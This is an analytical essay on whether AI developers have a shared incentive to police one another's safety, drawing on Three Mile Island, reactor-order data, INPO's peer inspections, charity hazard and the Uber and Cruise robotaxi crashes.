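In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both just announced preliminary filings for initial public offerings (IPOs), raised the possibility of slowing AI development through international coordination. Gary Marcus, an academic and prominent critic of AI hype, said in The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* that the slowdown talk "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing". He thought the companies were trying to address a public backlash against AI.

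Marcus therefore assumes that the companies do worry about a backlash, but he doubts they will do more than talk about it. Their offers committed the companies to little because each depended on what others did. Anthropic proposed a temporary halt on the condition that no competitor used it to get ahead, and few people expected anyone to meet that condition soon. In February it had also revised its internal guidelines to separate what it would avoid unilaterally from what the whole industry should avoid, and it did not promise to follow the second list by itself.

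A company that was only pretending to want restraint could safely make these offers. But a sincere company that feared losing its business to less careful rivals might make the same offers, so one cannot tell from the conditions whether a company is sincere.

The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Since 2023, OpenAI has called for an international authority, like the UN's nuclear watchdog, the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could limit how fast AI's capabilities grow. So it did not come up with the idea because of the share sale, although it may have chosen a convenient time to repeat it.

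Some employees have also made sacrifices to speak out. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic to raise the alarm. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote. He said that many executives and senior researchers softened their language in public and expressed more fear in private. Two colleagues who lead safety teams supported him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent.

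Coxon gave up his job, which is good evidence that he believes what he says. His colleagues' statements are hard to explain as ordinary marketing, since Hubinger admitted that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligent system aligned with human wishes. But all three were warning that AI might kill people, and their warnings don't show that their employer fears new restrictions or would spend money to make a rival safer.

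### What the companies want from nuclear regulators

AI companies now have an interest in how governments regulate nuclear power, because their data centres need so much electricity. Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute in November 2025, found that AI companies hoped to draw five to fifty gigawatts from nuclear energy by 2028. A large conventional reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop. The companies have therefore pressed for faster deployment, and some have invested in nuclear firms.

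According to Guerra and Khlaaf, the companies' claims of urgency have put unprecedented pressure on regulators to reconsider basic safety principles. These include the assumption that any dose of radiation, however small, adds some risk, and the requirement that plants keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable. Guerra and Khlaaf also argue that initiatives such as the White House's May 2025 order to reform the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reduce the independence of nuclear regulators. They warn that weaker safety could lead to an accident and to lasting public distrust of nuclear power.

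This suggests that the companies have taken Andreessen's lesson from nuclear history, that regulation held the industry back. If they thought mainly about how one careless operator damaged all the others, they might be more cautious about speeding up reactor licensing. In 2023 Altman accepted Graham's comparison with nuclear licensing as an argument for licensing AI.

But the companies' need for power is enough to explain their behaviour. A data centre owner wants cheap electricity soon, whatever it believes about Three Mile Island. A company can also consistently think that governments regulate reactors too strictly and AI too loosely. The pressure on nuclear regulators is therefore only weak evidence about what developers expect to happen to their own industry.

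### What would show that developers believe it

Developers who believe a rival's disaster would seriously harm them might fund a joint inspection body that could publish its findings, and let it inspect their own work. A developer that discovered a valuable safety technique might give it to competitors instead of using it to win their customers. It might also refuse profitable business with a careless company until that company improved.

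Other actions are harder to interpret. Public criticism of a rival's safety may protect the industry, but it may also win over the rival's customers. A report to a regulator is more convincing if it includes evidence others can check and if the accuser accepts the same scrutiny. Requests for legislation, such as those several chief executives made in 2026, carry little risk for a company while no law is likely to pass. The risk grows once a particular bill would impose real duties on the company or supporting it would offend the government.

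A company may also prepare for the aftermath of a disaster, for instance by planning what to ask of lawmakers. Such preparation would suggest that the company expects a backlash, but it would not make rivals more careful.

A developer's effort to make rivals safer at its own expense would be most convincing as evidence of real fear if it came before any accident. The absence of such efforts would be weaker evidence that the fear is rhetoric, because a frightened developer may still leave the work to others.

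## The case that a disaster would not bring restrictions on everyone

Developers would have no backlash to fear if governments let the industry carry on after a disaster, and little reason to police one another if governments punished only the company at fault. Both outcomes are predictions, because AI has not yet had an accident comparable to Three Mile Island. Governments might show restraint because they depend on AI and would find it difficult to restrict.

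### Why governments might hold back

In *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, Bianco (2026) calculated in October that 41 AI-connected companies made up 48.68 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. The count is broad and includes eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment. Among the earlier booms Bianco compared, only the nineteenth-century railway boom produced a higher concentration. According to *AI vs. the rest of the economy* (Phillips, 2026), the rest of the economy was growing much more slowly.

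A law that stopped developers from training or selling new models would therefore hurt many voters' savings. Some analysts quoted in ABC News' *How important is AI to the stock market?* (2026) already considered renewed scrutiny of AI a risk to share prices. But a frightening enough disaster would probably bring down those prices without any new law, and politicians would then have less to lose by passing one.

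Governments also fear losing to China. If the United States restricted its own developers, Chinese developers could carry on. A president who expects AI to decide military power may rather risk another accident than risk falling behind. Nuclear history offers some support for this, since governments restricted nuclear power but built thousands of nuclear weapons. A crackdown on AI might similarly make it harder for ordinary people to buy powerful chips while the leading laboratories continued their work.

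A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded, because anyone with a copy can make more. How much this limits governments depends on how much hardware dangerous AI requires. Many countries have tried to restrict strong encryption and mostly failed, since any computer can run it. But if the most capable models continue to need enormous numbers of specialised chips, governments can still control who builds the next one. They might even be harsher with large developers because they could do so little about the copies already in circulation.

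Federal restrictions would also be hard to pass. A federal law needs the approval of both houses of Congress and usually the president, and most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster. The parties could agree that an accident was terrible and still disagree about what caused it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could tighten the rules for reactors by itself, but no American agency can do that for frontier models. States could act sooner, as California did with SB 53.

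### Charity hazard

A government may rescue an industry it cannot do without. The tendency to take less care because one expects such help is called charity hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout describes the state as society's insurer of last resort, since no government can credibly promise to let a vital industry collapse or leave the victims of a disaster without relief. Ordinary insurers can charge careless customers more, but governments often provide their cover free. Trout cites the banks that were "too big to fail" in the 2008 financial crisis.

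Charity hazard affects AI developers if a disaster could be bad enough to require an emergency response and the government considers the industry too important to fail. Trout thinks the possible harms, such as biological attacks and failures of critical infrastructure, are clearly large enough. The industry also seems to Trout to be growing more important, and many commentators attribute that impression to its lobbying.

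Instead of a bailout, a government could pay to contain the damage or compensate victims, sparing the developer those costs, or it could offer the industry cheap loans and generous contracts. Trout looked briefly at the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and found that such help was quite limited, though the companies responsible did rely on the government's emergency services.

Trout says that a backlash and a bailout are "mutually exclusive to an extent". The chance of a bailout can therefore weaken the shared stake. In the earlier example of two developers, each saved 10 by skipping safety work, which added two percentage points to the chance of a backlash that would cost each of them 300. If there were a one-in-four chance that the government would instead rescue both and leave them with no loss, the expected cost of a disaster to each would fall from 300 to 225. The two gain from a system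 that makes both take care only if that cost is above 250, so they would rather both skip the work. Six developers, each exposed to the carelessness of five others, would still want such a system unless they put the chance of a rescue above about 72 per cent.

Governments can also rescue an industry and restrict it afterwards. The US government bailed out the banks in 2008 and tightened their rules in 2010. After an AI disaster, a government might compensate the victims, support the share prices of the largest companies and still ban the kind of model that caused the harm. So an executive who hopes for a rescue can't rule out a crackdown, but has less reason to spend money preventing one.

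A government can reduce charity hazard by making an industry pay for its own disasters. Trout reports that concern about this hazard led the United States to phase out its indemnity for reactor operators and make them cover more of one another's losses. A similar law for AI would give developers a shared stake even without a backlash.

### Why it matters whom the government punishes

A government might restrict the developer at fault and leave the others alone. That developer's customers would need another supplier, so its rivals would gain. Suppose, in the same example, that a disaster costs the developer at fault 300 and brings its rival 100 in new business. Skipping the safety work then has an expected cost of 6 for the careless developer and an expected gain of 2 for the rival. The rival therefore has no reason to pay for inspections and some reason to keep quiet about a danger it has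 noticed.

Punishing only the company responsible can still make developers careful if the penalty is above 500, the level at which taking care is in each developer's own interest. This ordinary deterrence may work better than peer pressure because the penalty falls on the company that can prevent the accident. But it gives no developer a selfish reason to care how safely its rivals work.

### What happened to self-driving cars

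Self-driving cars allow a test of this idea, because companies using similar technology have had serious accidents in places where their competitors also operated.

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber stopped its tests in every city. Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, who had courted the industry with light regulation, suspended Uber's testing in the state. The order did not apply to Waymo, Intel or Cruise, which were also testing around Phoenix (Korosec 2018, *Uber's Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Have Been Suspended by Arizona's Governor*).

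Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, announced within hours that it would start a ride service in Phoenix by the end of the year. Smith and Richardson reported in *Uber self-driving cars suspended from Arizona roads; Waymo moves ahead* that its chief executive, John Krafcik, said Waymo's technology would have detected Herzberg and avoided the crash. He was distinguishing his company from a careless rival, which is an easier way to protect a reputation than making the rival safer. By late May, Fortune (2018) reported, Uber had decided never to resume testing in Arizona.

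Some effects of the Uber crash did spread to other companies. Boston paused tests by two start-ups that had nothing to do with the crash, nuTonomy and Optimus Ride, according to Quartz's *Despite Uber's fatality, most carmakers are carrying on with self-driving tests*. Toyota paused its tests because it was concerned about the emotional effect on its drivers, while Ford kept testing. But nuTonomy was testing again by 29 March, and CleanTechnica's *NuTonomy Restarts Self-Driving Vehicle Testing In Boston Following Pause* (2018) attributed the short interruption partly to public relations.

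The second accident happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran her over and stopped. Its sensors did not detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its written report to federal regulators. It later admitted this and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California).

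On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars. The DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) said that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Route Fifty's *California suspends Cruise robotaxis, and questions mount* (2023) warned that the order could have major consequences for the whole industry. But The Truth About Cars' *California DMV Suspends Cruise Driverless Vehicle Permits* called it a "major victory" for Waymo, now the only company that could legally offer robotaxi rides in the state.

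The later record mostly supports the second view. On 11 January 2024, eleven weeks after suspending Cruise, the DMV allowed Waymo to expand into parts of Los Angeles and further down the San Francisco Peninsula. Waymo also needed approval from the California Public Utilities Commission to charge for rides there. Local governments and a taxi drivers' group protested, and Los Angeles's transport department wanted the state to wait for a bill that would give cities more control. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0002* (2024) approved the expansion on 1 March and ruled that the protesters were trying to reopen settled policy.

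General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. The suspension was probably not the only reason, since Cruise had lost billions of dollars (KQED, *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis*). Waymo was operating in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In California alone, it provided a record 1,528,823 driverless rides that month (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

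California did eventually adopt stricter rules for every company. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced in April that police could cite companies for their cars' traffic violations, and that companies must answer emergency crews' calls within 30 seconds and complete set distances of testing before each new stage. The announcement did not mention Cruise, and the same rules opened the state to heavy driverless trucks. They also let the DMV limit the size of a single company's fleet or where it may drive, which makes it easier to punish one company without restricting the others.

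### How far the comparison reaches

These two accidents injured or killed one person each, and investigators could identify the car and its owner at once. In California, the regulator could also suspend one company's permits under existing rules. A frontier model might cause harm in many places through people its developer has never met, and the United States does not issue permits for such models, so an agency would have none to suspend. A frightened legislature with no way to stop one company may pass a law that covers all of them.

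Whether restrictions reach every developer also depends on the cause of the accident. After Three Mile Island, the NRC tightened its rules for every reactor because poor operator training and confusing instruments were not unique to that plant. If one company caused an AI disaster by ignoring a known danger, the others could claim, as Krafcik did, that their own technology would have avoided it, but they would struggle to claim this if the cause was a training method that every developer uses. Developers therefore have more reason to worry about the faults they share than to stop a rival's reckless behaviour, even though peer pressure is supposed to prevent such behaviour.

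### The forecast that a disaster would curtail AI research

In June 2022, lc, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, made the opposite forecast in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* (2022). lc was replying to pessimists who noted that Covid-19 killed millions of people and governments still neglected to prepare for the next pandemic. The pessimists expected governments to neglect AI after a disaster as well.

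The writer lc considered Three Mile Island a better guide than a pandemic. The accident did not conclusively kill anybody, yet by lc's account activists used it to win rules that made new reactors uneconomic. People regard a pandemic as a natural event, whereas the public, the press and politicians can blame an industry for a meltdown. Google and Facebook were already unpopular, and lc thought it naive to suppose that they could escape the consequences of millions of deaths.

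The pessimists could point to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. American laboratories were still doing it after the pandemic. lc replied that Covid had not come from an American laboratory of this kind, and that the public did not know enough to realize it should think worse of those laboratories anyway. This implies that restrictions depend on whom people blame, which fits fairly well with what happened later. In May 2025, when his administration was blaming the pandemic on a laboratory in China, President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

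The pandemic also shows how a developer might escape blame, since scientists still disagreed about its origin five years after it began. One reader of the post imagined a nuclear warhead exploding in a city, with some experts blaming an AI that hacked the controls and others blaming terrorists or poor security. By the time the evidence pointed to an AI, the explosion would no longer be news, and nobody would know whose AI it was. Another reader agreed that a large disaster would bring strong regulation, but thought small disasters were more likely and doubted they would have the same effect.

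lc did not expect the response to be sensible. The model was the American reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which included new security agencies and "a war in the wrong country". At the mild end, developers would face something like the approval process for new drugs, and at the severe end something like the obstacles to opening a nuclear plant. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, objected that the title was too confident. He thought a warning shot might either slow AI development or speed it up, and that nobody knew which.

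### Preparing for the backlash

Some people who expect a backlash want to have good policies ready for it. A research fellow who studied Three Mile Island for this purpose found that public opinion can change very quickly. Before the accident, about 60 per cent of Americans supported building more nuclear plants and about 30 per cent opposed it. Immediately afterwards, about 45 per cent were on each side.

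The accident's severity did not explain the reaction, since earlier American nuclear accidents had killed people and attracted far less attention. The fellow put more weight on the press and on distrust of the authorities. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a utility that covers up a near-meltdown, had opened less than two weeks earlier, and after the accident the plant's spokesmen had to retract their reassurances. Political allies also mattered. Opponents of nuclear power were more successful in Germany, where the new Green Party took up their cause, than in France, where no party did.

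The fellow concluded that AI safety advocates should find allies and write detailed proposals before an accident, because legislators who do not understand a technology are likely to regulate it badly. But the study took only about 50 hours and is based on one case, and the fellow called it relatively weak evidence. The fellow also warned that people may find AI risks harder to grasp than a meltdown, that American politics has become more partisan, and that the AI industry may have more power to resist new laws than the nuclear industry had.

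If such preparation succeeds, it could weaken the developers' shared stake. A well-drafted law might impose heavy duties on companies that cannot show their models are safe and light ones on those that can. Careful developers would then have less to fear from a rival's disaster than if it led to a hurried ban on everyone.

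## Whether Three Mile Island ended US reactor orders

People who warn of a backlash against AI often assume that Three Mile Island ended the growth of American nuclear power. There is good evidence that the accident made reactors already under construction slower and more expensive to finish, but poor evidence that it stopped utilities from ordering new ones. The evidence on whether it kept the industry from recovering later is inconclusive.

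### Orders before and after the accident

The US Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) counted reactor orders and cancellations. It treated a reactor as ordered once a utility had contracted for the system that produces the steam, because announcing a plant or applying for a permit committed the utility to very little.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled |
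|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 41 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 7 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 14 |
| 1979 | 0 | 8 |
| 1980 | 0 | 16 |
| 1981 | 0 | 6 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 |

In the four calendar years before the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, US utilities ordered 13 reactors and cancelled 38. Orders had already collapsed between 1974 and 1975, so the accident could have ended only the few still coming in.

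Of the 100 cancellations in the table, 52 came before 1979. The energy researchers Hultman and Koomey put the share at 40 per cent in *Three Mile Island* (2013), but they counted cancellations up to 2010, including those after 1982. In *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause…?* (2011), they pointed out that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973. This is weaker evidence than the fall in orders, because some of those cancellations came after the accident and may have been partly caused by it.

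### Why utilities stopped ordering

Utilities had to decide on new reactors about a decade before they needed the electricity. From around 1960 until the early 1970s, demand grew by about 7 per cent a year, which doubles it in ten years. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, growth fell to about 3 per cent, which adds only a third in ten years. Utilities that had planned for demand to double now had far too many reactors on order.

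According to Koomey and Hultman, utilities normally aim for 15 to 20 per cent more generating capacity than peak demand requires, but the surplus rose quickly to 27 per cent in 1974 and 35 per cent in 1975. It stayed between 30 and 41 per cent until 1984.

Interest rates also rose, reaching about 20 per cent between 1979 and 1981. High rates hurt nuclear power more than most industries because a reactor costs a great deal to build and earns nothing until it opens. A utility that borrowed $1 billion five years before opening a plant would owe about $1.5 billion on opening day at 8 per cent interest and about $2.5 billion at 20 per cent.

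Finally, the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 let independent companies compete to generate power. Utilities had been able to charge customers for expensive plants, but in a competitive market investors bear the risk that a plant will cost too much. Independent companies and other non-utility producers generated 71 billion kilowatt-hours in 1979 and almost 400 billion in 1995.

The surplus best fits the timing of the collapse in orders, since both came in 1974 and 1975. Interest rates peaked after the last order, and independent generation grew mostly in the 1980s, so they help explain why orders did not return but not why they stopped. Koomey and Hultman also blame the industry's haste, because some utilities began construction with as little as a tenth of the design complete. The last cause they give is the industry's loss of public credibility, which they attribute partly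 to Three Mile Island. They argue that the other causes together mattered more than the accident, but accept that probably nobody will ever know exactly how much each contributed.

The Energy Information Administration collected the utilities' reasons for the 100 cancellations, and most utilities gave more than one. Lower demand forecasts contributed to about half of the cancellations, and trouble raising money contributed to 44. Changing or uncertain regulation contributed to 37 but was never the only reason. Cheaper alternatives contributed to 18, and state authorities blocked six reactors by refusing to certify them.

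The agency warned that a company's stated reason for a decision may not be the real one, but the timing of the answers is still informative. If new safety rules after the accident had caused most of the later cancellations, utilities should have blamed regulation more often from 1979 onwards, but they blamed it about equally often throughout the period. They did cite cheaper alternatives more often in later years, and the new rules may have contributed to that by making reactors more expensive.

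Weak demand was only part of the problem, since it affected coal, oil and gas plants too, and utilities cancelled only 39 of those between 1972 and 1982. Together they had about a fifth of the capacity of the cancelled reactors. Reactors were more vulnerable because they cost more, took longer to build and had a less predictable final price. Regulation had contributed to all three problems well before 1979.

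### A decade of tightening without a meltdown

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites Benson's 2021 dissertation, *Three Essays on the Political Economy of Nuclear Power*, as quantitative evidence of the backlash to Three Mile Island. But Benson's measurements of licensing show that regulation began to increase sharply around 1970, nine years before the accident.

*Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) describes how a court ruling slowed reactor licensing. In July 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed reactors, had to make its own assessment of each plant's environmental effects. Licensing then stopped for 18 months. The commission took an average of 14 months to review applications for the construction permits it issued before the ruling, and 33 months for applications it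 received afterwards. Reviews had already begun to lengthen in the late 1960s, so the ruling was not the only cause.

Benson also counted the documents in which the regulator's staff advised utilities on how to design and build plants that met the rules. The staff issued 36 new ones in 1973, the most in any year, and revised 30 in 1978. Activity slowed in 1979, perhaps because few utilities were applying to build reactors or because the accident occupied the staff. These counts are a rough measure, since some documents explained old rules.

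Much of the pressure came from environmental groups, local opponents and engineers who doubted that emergency cooling systems would work. After long hearings on those systems, the regulator adopted stricter requirements and, unusually, applied them to reactors that already had licences. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until there was a solution for their waste. Utilities therefore faced considerable regulatory backlash before any American power reactor had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island. If AI follows the same course, developers could prevent every disaster and still face heavy restrictions because of concerns about electricity prices or jobs.

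Some of the delay may have made reactors safer. Benson compared reactors of similar age and size and found that those with a 1 per cent longer review for their operating licence later reported about 0.4 per cent fewer safety incidents. Benson does not claim to have proved that the longer reviews caused this. The incidents were also minor, so their number may be a poor guide to the chance of a meltdown.

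### What the accident did to unfinished reactors

About 94 American reactors were under construction when the accident happened. The NRC then stopped issuing operating licences for about ten months while its staff investigated the accident and reviewed the rules. It also began to require an approved evacuation plan before licensing a plant.

The evacuation rule gave opponents a new way to stop a reactor, because state and local governments could refuse to help with the plan. Suffolk County and New York State fought the Shoreham plant on Long Island, whose owner had nothing to do with the accident in Pennsylvania. They argued that nobody could evacuate the island in an emergency. Cooper (2012), in *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics, Fukushima Reignites the Never-Ending Debate*, attributes Shoreham's retirement to state and local government.

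The NRC also enforced its safety rules more strictly, according to Cooper. New requirements are especially expensive for a half-built plant. Benson's *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2022) recounts how one American engineering firm described a "triple penalty" for design changes, since the builder pays for the original work, for removing it and for doing it again. The paper also reports that the accident affected building times, although an earlier worldwide study by Csereklyei and colleagues found no significant effect.

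Reactors that were under construction in 1979 and eventually opened had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier reactors, according to a 2016 study by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus that *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* cites. The figure excludes interest, so high interest rates did not inflate it directly. Some of these plants took 13 to 17 years to build, according to the part of the same analysis published by AEI, a Washington think tank.

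This comparison does not show how much of the increase the accident caused. Costs were already rising quickly, and some utilities built more slowly because they no longer needed the power. Koomey and Hultman found that construction times rose most for plants begun in 1973 and 1974. By 1979 those plants were far enough along for new rules to require expensive rebuilding, which fits the idea that the accident delayed them. But demand had also weakened just as utilities began building them.

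Cooper tried to separate these influences statistically, using data on 251 planned reactors and about two dozen possible influences, including the number of safety rules, the growth of demand and the builder's experience. Utilities were less likely to finish a reactor when rules were stricter, when demand grew slowly and after Three Mile Island. The accident therefore made a difference beyond the other conditions Cooper measured. The size of its effect is still uncertain, because a variable that marks the years after 1979 also captures any other changes around that time that the model leaves out.

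Utilities finished 52 of the 94 reactors and abandoned 42. Before the accident, they had abandoned only three reactors after construction began, compared with 32 between 1980 and 1984. High interest rates and surplus capacity probably explain many of these decisions. Even so, the accident clearly imposed new burdens on utilities across the country, including those that had run their plants well.

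### Whether the industry would have recovered

Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, argue that without the Three Mile Island accident, the American nuclear power industry would have survived a bad decade as demand returned, and the country would now have about 200 more reactors.

They used a method called synthetic control. Nobody can observe a United States without Three Mile Island, so they built a substitute from other countries. They gave each country a weight, chosen so that the weighted average followed the number of American reactors as closely as possible before 1979. They then assumed that the United States would have continued to follow this average if the accident had not happened. The estimated effect is the difference between the two in later years:

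| Year | Actual US reactors | Synthetic US reactors |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 78 | 49 |
| 1980 | 119 | 116 |
| 1990 | 114 | 199 |
| 2000 | 105 | 225 |
| 2020 | 96 | 284 |

The method depends on a good match before the accident, and the match here is poor. The two totals are close in 1980, but the synthetic United States had added 67 reactors since 1970, while the real one had added only 41. The synthetic total was therefore already growing much faster and would probably have overtaken the real one even without an accident.

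The choice of comparison countries also favours a large estimate of the accident's effect. Poberejsky and Gex considered Belgium, Spain and Sweden unsuitable because they too had tightened regulation and cut back reactor construction. They considered countries that kept building, such as France, Japan and the Soviet Union, a plausible control group. Excluding Belgium, Spain and Sweden makes sense if Three Mile Island caused their cutbacks. But if they cut back because of weak demand or rising costs, they show what might have happened in the United States without the accident. Poberejsky and Gex describe no adjustment for electricity demand or interest rates. A count of reactors also barely reflects the 1975 collapse in orders, because utilities were still building reactors they had ordered earlier.

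Poberejsky and Gex reject the demand explanation, arguing that investors can't suddenly have lost interest because 94 reactors were under construction in 1979 and many later received licences. But a utility that has spent $1 billion on a reactor may sensibly spend another $500 million to finish it, even if it would never begin a new one. They do show that the NRC issued no construction permits for decades after 1979. They call this a de facto moratorium, but Benson found that the regulator had never rejected an application for a construction permit. Whenever an application failed, the utility had withdrawn it.

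Poberejsky and Gex also argue that the accident stopped innovation. Patents for obtaining energy from radioactive sources fell from about 250 a year to around 30 in 1980. However, patents for nuclear reactors and for nuclear power plants belong to separate categories, and neither shows a similar drop. This casts doubt on the study's estimate that reactors would have become three times as powerful without the accident.

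Other evidence suggests that a recovery would have been difficult. In 1982 the Energy Information Administration projected that, among plants opening in 1995, nuclear power would be significantly cheaper than coal only in New England and the South Atlantic states. Costs and delays had also grown in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded in the 1980s that no electric utility would seriously consider a new nuclear plant (OTA).

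The accident may still have contributed to that reluctance. The new safety rules made reactors more expensive compared with coal. The accident also gave utilities and their lenders a reason for caution unrelated to regulation. Eric Van Loon of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear power, said that a $2 billion investment "could disintegrate in 30 seconds" (Time, 1983, *Four years after the big scare, nuclear power remains troubled*).

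The industry also did not return to its old size once the recession and the highest interest rates had passed. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*, the only reactors that utilities have both ordered and finished since the accident are two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which began supplying electricity in 2023 and 2024. Such a long gap is hard to blame on either the conditions of 1979 or the accident alone, since cheaper competitors and the loss of experienced builders would also have kept utilities away. The accident may well have made a recovery less likely, but nobody has shown that the industry would have recovered without it.

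### What an AI developer could lose

An accident may do the most damage to an industry that is already in trouble. In 1979 utilities had about a third more capacity than they needed at peak demand, so the country could manage without new reactors, and many utilities were looking for a way out of their orders. If an AI accident happened during a boom, restrictions would meet more resistance. If it happened after a collapse in AI investment, it might put struggling companies out of business, and people might later blame the regulations for the industry's whole decline.

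Developers who blame the whole decline of nuclear power on one accident will overestimate how much they could lose from a backlash. In the earlier example, a system that made both developers take care was worthwhile only if each would lose more than 250 from a backlash. Suppose each expects to lose 400 after a disaster, but half of that loss would have come anyway from weak demand. The backlash then accounts for only 200 of each developer's loss, so neither gains from the system.

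In another respect, AI developers may have more to fear than the utilities did. The Energy Information Administration estimated that utilities had spent about $10 billion on the 100 cancelled reactors, and found that customers and taxpayers bore most of the cost. State regulators usually let a utility recover much of its spending on an abandoned plant through electricity bills. AI developers have no captive customers to charge, so if new rules made a half-finished data centre or an expensive model useless, the developer and its investors would bear most of the loss unless the government rescued them.

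The accident also threatened investments that utilities had already made. In 1983, according to Time, 83 reactors had operating licences and 59 more were on the way. A utility that planned no more orders still had good reason to worry about the next accident, since stricter rules could delay a plant it was building or shut down one it was running. The end of new orders, which people usually cite as the warning to AI developers, would have given such a utility much less reason to care how other utilities ran their plants.

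## How nuclear utilities came to police one another, and whether AI developers could

American utilities acted on that worry in December 1979, nine months after the accident, by founding INPO to inspect one another's reactors. President Carter's commission had recommended such a body, according to Claims Journal (2010). The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives a more self-interested motive, the industry's wish "to head off more onerous government action". Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* was the first in-depth history of what followed, and its title describes how the utilities had come to see their position.

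### How INPO works

INPO reviews every American reactor about every two years. A team of its own staff and specialists on loan from other utilities watches people at work and compares what they do with the industry's best practice, a higher standard than the law requires. Jim Ellis, then INPO's president, described the system in 2010 to the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, in testimony covered by World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. He said about 13,000 specialists had taken part by then and had taken ideas back to their own plants.

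The utility's chief executive hears the findings in person. INPO also rates each plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public, but its president shows them to the industry's chief executives at a closed meeting each year. The head of a badly run utility has to sit among peers whose own companies could suffer from its next mistake.

A bad rating can cost money too. The utilities insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer, so each helps pay for the others' losses. NEIL sells policies only to INPO members and uses INPO's inspections in setting premiums, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. A utility that left INPO would therefore lose this insurance. In its first 15 years, INPO also persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay opening them until they had dealt with a safety problem.

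The NRC can take away a licence, which INPO cannot, but it leaves much of the oversight of training to INPO. In an interview for *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, called INPO's reviews "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh had a reason to praise them, having defended plans for fewer government inspections by pointing to the industry's own safety culture.

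American reactors have improved greatly since 1979. Ellis said that a typical reactor produced 63 per cent of its maximum output in the 1980s and 91 per cent by 2010. Automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor to none, and workers' routine radiation exposure fell by a factor of six. INPO does not deserve all the credit, because the NRC tightened its rules in the same years and operators gained experience. No group of American utilities stayed outside INPO to serve as a comparison.

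Much of this improvement also paid for itself. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. A utility that follows INPO's advice may therefore save money even if no other utility follows it, which makes free-riding less tempting. An AI developer that spends money to prevent a rare catastrophe doesn't get regular savings like these.

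### How INPO helped to remove a utility's executives

Rees describes how INPO helped bring down the leaders of Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's inspectors found clear signs of decline there in December 1984 and told the company's two top executives. A year later they rated the plant 5. INPO's president, Zack Pate, complained that the executives were defensive, and in April 1986 he met them privately after operators mishandled the reactor's control rods. The company had not trained its operators on similar mistakes at other plants. That November, INPO improved the rating to 4.

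Less than five months later, on 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators were sleeping on shift. The NRC had heard about it from General Electric engineers whom the utility had hired to make its operators more professional. The engineers had first complained to management, without success. When the utility interviewed its workers, some described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one recalled a time when everyone there was asleep.

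Philadelphia Electric blamed the plant's staff, but INPO thought the head office was at fault. In September 1987 INPO's inspectors again gave Peach Bottom a 5. That month the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, rebuked the executives. A spokesman told the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) that it was the strongest tongue-lashing he had ever heard Zech give. On 11 January 1988 Pate wrote to the company's board that the operators' conduct was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", that the problem came from the top, and that nobody in the head office had been held accountable. He asked the company to send copies of the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and senior officials at the NRC.

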